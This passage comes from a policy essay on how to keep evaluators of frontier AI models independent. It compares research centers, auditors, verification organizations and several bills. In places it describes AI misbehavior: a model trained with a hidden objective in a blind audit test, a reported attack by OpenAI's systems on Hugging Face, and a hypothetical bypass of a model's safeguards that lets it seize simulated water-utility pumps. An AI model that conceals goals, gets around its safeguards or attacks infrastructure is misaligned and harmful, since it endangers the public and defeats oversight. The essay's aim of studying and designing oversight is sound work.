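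Evaluators could also publish dated, specific predictions and score them a year later. For example, "Users will not get this model to break into a fully patched company network for under $1,000 in the next six months" could turn out to be false, while "This model poses moderate cyber risk" is too vague to score. When someone later discovered a hazard, the evaluator would report whether it had tested for the hazard, missed it or lacked the access to look. After OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, such a report from anyone who had tested them would have been more informative than a general statement that evaluation is difficult. Evaluators should also count false alarms, or they could get a perfect record by warning about every model.

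A blind test gives an answer sooner. In one 2025 test, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had only an ordinary customer's access and couldn't examine the model's internals or training data, failed. The experiment involved a single model with an artificial problem, but it tested the investigators as well as the model, and it suggested that a competent evaluator may fail just because it has too little access.

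A larger version might give an evaluator 20 models, ten of them with planted hazards. Without the ten clean models, an evaluator could get a perfect score by calling every model dangerous. Even an evaluator that found all ten hazards might miss as many as a quarter of similar ones in the future, because ten is too few to rule out luck. Developers would have to supply realistic models, and somebody else would have to keep secret which ones had hazards. The unannounced re-checks in Gujarat were similar, but the inspectors there could return to the same chimney with a meter.

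Accreditation is easier to organize but less informative. An accrediting body can check that an evaluator trains its staff, secures its computers, keeps records and follows a written method. The AI Evaluator Forum's checklist covers some related topics, but evaluators fill it in themselves. California's new law on verification organizations may lead to something stricter. A certificate should depend partly on results. The international standard for testing laboratories already calls for them to compare results with other laboratories where possible. An accrediting body for AI evaluators could require a blind test every year and publish all the scores.

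## Whether the research-center model fits AI

Before anyone accredits AI evaluators, governments have to decide what kind of organizations they want. One option is a new federal research center for AI, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends. The argument for copying the older centers has four premises:

1. The research centers judged more independently than the alternatives.
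2. Their rules were the reason.
3. The government can set up the same rules for AI.
4. Some sponsor will want the truth about AI models.

If one of these were false, an AI research center could still be a good idea, but the history would be a poor argument for it.

### The centers and their alternatives

Research centers were better placed than manufacturers to judge the manufacturers' products. An engineer at Aerospace, for example, gained nothing when the Air Force bought a particular company's rocket.

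The comparison with government staff is much less clear. A group inside the Pentagon produced the 1950 bombing study, one of the bluntest reports of the period. New Mexico's evaluation group, which was never an FFRDC, criticized the Energy Department for more than twenty years. GAO's consultants ranked government staff last in 1986, but mainly because of pay and civil service rules. Nobody seems to have given the same question to a research center, a government laboratory and a consulting firm and compared the answers.

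People also mostly remember the centers that survived. The government created more than 70 defense centers and now has about ten. If the forgotten ones usually wrote what their sponsors wanted to hear, RAND and Aerospace make the whole group look more independent than it was.

This is a fair warning, but bad advice was seldom the known reason a center lost its status, so survival didn't depend simply on honesty. A sponsor may also keep an agreeable center and drop a blunt one, which would make the group look less independent than it was. So we should be unsure how independent the average center was, and not assume it was less independent than the famous ones.

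### How much the rules explain

RAND and the Army's Operations Research Office each worked outside the civil service for one main military customer, and each fell out with its customer around 1961. RAND got its funding back, but the Army closed the office to remove its director, Ellis Johnson.

Two cases can't prove much, and Johnson may have been harder to work with than anyone at RAND. But similar arrangements led to very different results, so something other than the arrangements must have mattered. By then RAND had found a second patron in the Defense Secretary's office, and Johnson's office had no comparable patron.

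Federal rules mainly protect a center's judgment from suppliers, not from a sponsor that can cut its budget. Centers usually got that second protection through special arrangements, such as RAND's other clients or the research money the University of Rochester secured at the Center for Naval Analyses. A government that copied only the Federal Acquisition Regulation would omit these arrangements.

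The best evidence that rules can make evaluators more honest comes from the Gujarat experiment, which tested random assignment, better pay and surprise re-checks. An ordinary FFRDC agreement includes none of these measures.

### Access, pay and speed

Some of the centers' rules would be easy to reuse. A new AI center could promise not to sell models or work for developers, and the government could sign a five-year agreement with it.

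Access is harder to secure for AI. Aerospace's right of entry depended on the Air Force's power as the buyer. The government buys AI too, but it is one customer among many, and being a customer isn't always enough to get access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data from its own automated system. When the state auditor asked for that data, the agency failed to provide it completely or on time. An AI center would need a law giving it access, or contract terms as firm as the Air Force's.

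An AI evaluation center would also need to run its own tests. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Among the African projects, evaluators that designed the tests but didn't control the computing power, data, funding and model access were at most partly independent. In one joint test in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation, but there is no record that they ran the models. Even a highly skilled American laboratory would have a similar weakness if it depended on free computing credits from developers.

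AI companies also pay far more than the government does. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a researcher who has just finished a PhD often gets twice the cap on most federal pay, and a senior researcher gets five times the cap or more. An FFRDC can pay above the cap, but the sponsor has to provide the money. If the cap is about $200,000, thirty senior researchers paid five times that would cost $30 million a year. That could use up the whole budget of the smaller laboratory the proposal describes, leaving nothing for computing power. Congress might also object to such salaries, as it did at Aerospace in 1961.

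The laboratory wouldn't have to match these salaries. Many leading industry researchers have looked for university jobs at much lower pay because they want to choose their own problems and publish. A research center could offer both, but only if its sponsor allowed publication. An order like the one CAISI reportedly received in June would take away one of the laboratory's main advantages over employers that pay five times as much.

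Speed is another problem. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up. The Commerce Department, for example, announced its plan for a cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE in September 2014. Leading AI companies now release a model about every two months, so a developer could release nine models before a new center opened. The nuclear waste center, by contrast, had two decades to learn its subject before the license application arrived.

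A center can grow faster if it starts with people who already work together, as Aerospace did in 1960. Commerce could, for example, add an AI division to its cybersecurity center. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that center's focus is too narrow for general model testing, but the division could start work while the government plans something larger.

Some of what an evaluator checks also changes slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing each major release separately, and using automated monitoring for behavior that changes from day to day. A center with a five-year agreement would suit the governance and culture reviews, but its findings about a particular model would have to expire when the developer significantly changed that model.

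### A sponsor that wants the truth

The Air Force lost a satellite when a rocket failed, so it wanted Aerospace to find the faults. An AI developer that pays for an evaluation has more to gain from approval, because other people may suffer any harm the model causes. A government may want speed because it is competing with China, or secrecy because a model is good at breaking into networks.

The proposed laboratory's sponsor would be the Commerce Department, whose job under the administration's AI Action Plan includes promoting exports of American AI. One of the laboratory's own aims would be to promote "the trusted adoption of U.S. AI products abroad." A trade official about to sign an export agreement would not welcome a report that the leading American model was easy to hijack. This conflict of interest would exist from the start, though it would be milder than the one at the SDI Institute,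 whose sponsor existed only to develop missile defense.

The secrecy of the government's current tests isn't encouraging either. After Protect Democracy sued to see the framework for judging frontier models, officials handed over 132 pages of records. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), these revealed the framework only "very partly."

A research center can be useful even if its sponsor doesn't want the whole truth. The government runs networks that AI models could attack, and it buys models, so it would probably want honest answers about whether a model can shut down a power grid or whether a Chinese model contains hidden flaws. But it might be less eager to hear that an American company should delay a release.

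If no single sponsor wants an honest answer, joint funding from two sponsors with opposing interests may work better. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers, and keeps both away from the committees that review its research. Kalkar and colleagues offer it as a possible model. An AI version might take money from developers and from insurers, who would have to pay for some of the damage if an AI model caused an accident.

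### Five designs

Congress would fund the National AI Laboratory as an FFRDC, and Commerce would choose an outside organization to run it. Commerce would also set the lab's objectives, and an expanded CAISI would help oversee the work. The smaller version would employ dozens of researchers and support staff. The Federation of American Scientists compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, with about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

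The proposal promises researchers the freedom to publish, and it cites experts who thought the best sponsors set "the what" and let laboratories decide "the how." This protects the researchers' methods, but it doesn't stop a sponsor from avoiding awkward questions or guarantee that researchers could publish a particular finding over Commerce's objection.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes leaving the testing to private auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit them, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The paper's four main recommendations cover oversight, accreditation, funding and assignment, but not publication.

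The proposal argues that the testing itself should happen outside federal agencies because recent Supreme Court decisions have made them less independent. That is a good reason to use private auditors, but the same political pressure could also affect the clearinghouse that assigns them. The opt-in fee is another weakness because a developer that expected a harsh audit could choose not to take part.

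**Independent verification organizations** are private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems against set criteria. The most detailed plan comes from Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for organizations that could benefit from more evaluation work.

Under this plan, a law would make AI companies pay into a common fund. A separately governed administrator, helped by an allocation committee, would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of work. A company could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The plan responds partly to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks that wanted a top rating for risky mortgage securities could go from one rating agency to another until they got it.

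Lawmakers would decide which uses of AI needed checking, and the evaluator would write down its questions and methods before testing. An arbitrator would make binding decisions about access. If a company still withheld something important, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company would not pass by hiding records. The company and an oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get a structured statement of the result and its limits. Most of the bodies in this plan don't exist yet.

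*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes using private auditors, either nonprofit or for-profit. Companies would still choose and pay their auditors at first, but the paper calls for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. It also recommends that no single client provide a large share of an auditor's income. Other fields cap that share at 10 or 15 percent, but AI auditors might need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers.

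Auditors would choose their own tests and measures of success, within predefined criteria. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it. A nonprofit oversight board would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The public would see a summary or a redacted report, and the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full version. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, so it is partly a proposal by evaluators for their own field.

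*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Taxpayers would presumably pay for the testing. The government would set safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISSI could also make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grew.

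The Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises more transparency from the companies but doesn't mention publishing the government evaluators' reports.

### Bills and state laws

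Lawmakers have so far been more willing to license evaluators than to require evaluations. The table combines information from Kalkar and colleagues, Hashim and colleagues, and Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who must undergo evaluation | Who evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September | Nobody | Organizations the state designates |
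| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May | Nobody | Up to five approved organizations, in a pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Auditors financially independent of frontier companies |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | In talks between the two chambers | Developers of the most capable models | Independent evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised federal bill | Very large frontier developers, every six months in the July version | Organizations licensed through Commerce |
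| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the US Senate | Developers of advanced models, which need approval before release | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | US House discussion draft | Frontier developers, before internal or public use | Government evaluators |

The Massachusetts provision is part of an economic development bill and will expire if the two chambers don't agree by January 5, 2027. Connecticut tries to get companies to volunteer for verification by letting them use a successful result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits, but this also gives them a reason to want a lenient evaluator.

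Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent, but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that would designate them. So developers will probably choose their own auditors, unless later rules change this.

The White House has moved faster than Congress. President Trump's June executive order asked developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). More recently, a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Some auditing is probably better than none, but if developers can hire any auditor they like, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system more than it resembles Aerospace.

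### The designs against past failures

Each row of the next table describes one way an evaluator can lose its independence. The entries are judgments about proposals, and a final law could change several of them.

| Failure | National AI Laboratory | Clearinghouse | Verification organizations with a common fund | *Frontier AI Auditing* | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner with a stake | Strong: FFRDC conflict rules | Partial: depends on accreditation | Strong: conflict checks before each assignment | Partial: limits on stakes and on income from one client | Strong: evaluators work for the government |
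| Removable director | Partial: an outside operator employs the director | Partial: auditors are private, the clearinghouse is federal | Partial: evaluators are private but can lose their license | Partial: auditors are private but can lose accreditation | Weak: the administration can replace officials |
| Single budget holder | Weak: money comes through Commerce | Partial: many payers, one distributor | Partial: one fund, with a protected reserve | Partial: several clients, but few large ones | Weak: depends on Congress and the administration |
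| Blocked publication | Weak: no guarantee for a particular finding | Weak: not among the main recommendations | Partial: a public statement each time, details confidential | Partial: a summary or redacted report | Weak: no announced rule for evaluators' reports |
| Withdrawn access | Weak without a new law | Weak: developers opt in | Strong: binding arbitration, if a law requires it | Partial: refusal counts against the company | Strong: evaluators work inside by law |
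| Undisclosed personal ties | Partial: depends on the sponsor's rules | Partial: depends on accreditation | Strong: disclosure and recusal | Strong: public registers and waiting periods | Partial: depends on federal ethics rules |
| Selection by the party judged | Strong | Strong for companies that join | Strong | Weak until payment and selection change | Strong |

The SAFE AI Act offers evaluators the most protection from developers but the least from the administration. An evaluator inside OpenAI could demand records that the company wanted to hide, but the evaluator's boss would work for the President. The National AI Laboratory is also vulnerable to the administration. Its outside operator gives the director some protection, but no more than Johns Hopkins could give Johnson.

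A common fund prevents a developer from punishing an evaluator by taking its business elsewhere. But it also puts one administrator in control of the budget, and evaluators that get all their work from that administrator will want to please it. Kalkar and colleagues would limit this with published rules for assigning work and a reserve for repeat tests that neither developers nor the original evaluator could block.

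Longer commitments would help too. Meta created an Oversight Board to hear appeals about its decisions on users' posts and put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board's first six years. A separate group of trustees must approve ending a board member's contract early. Meta can't easily fire a critic under these terms, but the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust.

The designs could also work together. For example, government evaluators could guarantee access under the SAFE AI Act, while a private evaluator paid from the common fund repeated a sample of their tests. A White House official who wanted to soften a finding would then need two organizations to agree. Using both evaluators would cost more and give more people access to companies' secrets, so it would best suit the few models that could do the most damage.

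### A hazard found a week before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model, and the administration wants the release because it has promised the model to an allied government. A week before the release, an evaluator finds a simple way around the model's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model takes control of the pumps at a simulated water utility in 6 of 20 attempts.

If the evaluator is the National AI Laboratory, its staff repeat the test on Tuesday, get a similar result and tell Commerce. The main advantage of working for the government is that Commerce can quickly warn the federal officials who protect water systems, and staff with security clearances can discuss the details with them.

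On Wednesday the developer adds a filter, and the model succeeds in 1 of 20 attempts. The laboratory thinks attackers will find another way around the filter and wants two more weeks. The developer and the Commerce official who arranged the export deal consider the problem solved, and the official asks the laboratory to describe the hazard as "mitigated."

The laboratory's director can refuse because the operator, not Commerce, employs the director. But Commerce will help decide next year's budget. Even if the director does refuse, the officials who receive the honest report want the release, and they can ignore the report because an FFRDC can only give advice. The public may never hear about the disagreement.

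Now suppose the evaluator is a verification organization paid from a common fund. The developer can't replace the evaluator or withhold its fee. It also can't claim that nobody agreed to a test on water systems, because the plan is already on file. The evaluator sends its full findings to the developer and the oversight body on Tuesday. The developer adds the same filter on Wednesday, and on Thursday the evaluator retests the model and says it still isn't satisfied.

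The dispute goes to a panel of other evaluators, which can't finish by Monday. Kalkar and colleagues want findings to be "evidence, not verdicts," so the evaluator can't stop the release either. The model comes out on schedule, and the public learns only after the release that the evaluator found a serious problem and the developer disputed it. That is still probably more than the public would have learned from the laboratory. The utilities might also get their warning later, because it would have to come through the oversight body.

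The timing could be just as bad under a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a rule that would give evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to notify Commerce of an imminent danger. An evaluator that finished on Saturday could legally report on Tuesday, the day after the release.

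The government could then block the model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Someone would have to estimate how many people might get hurt if attackers used the model against a real water system. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. One good reason for a high threshold is to keep officials from blocking a model because they dislike the company that made it. Anthropic has reason to worry about that after its dispute with the Pentagon.

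In both versions of the example, the developer releases the model unless somebody intervenes, so delay favors the developer. The MONITOR Act would reverse this by requiring approval before release. The model would stay unreleased while the evaluator and the developer argued about the filter, which would give the developer a reason to settle the argument quickly and to involve evaluators earlier than a week before the launch.

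The government could still approve a model it wanted released. The law could at least require the Commerce Secretary to sign a public statement whenever the department approved a model over an evaluator's unresolved objection. The statement could leave out how the attack worked. Vannevar Bush wanted the Joint Chiefs to keep a similar record.
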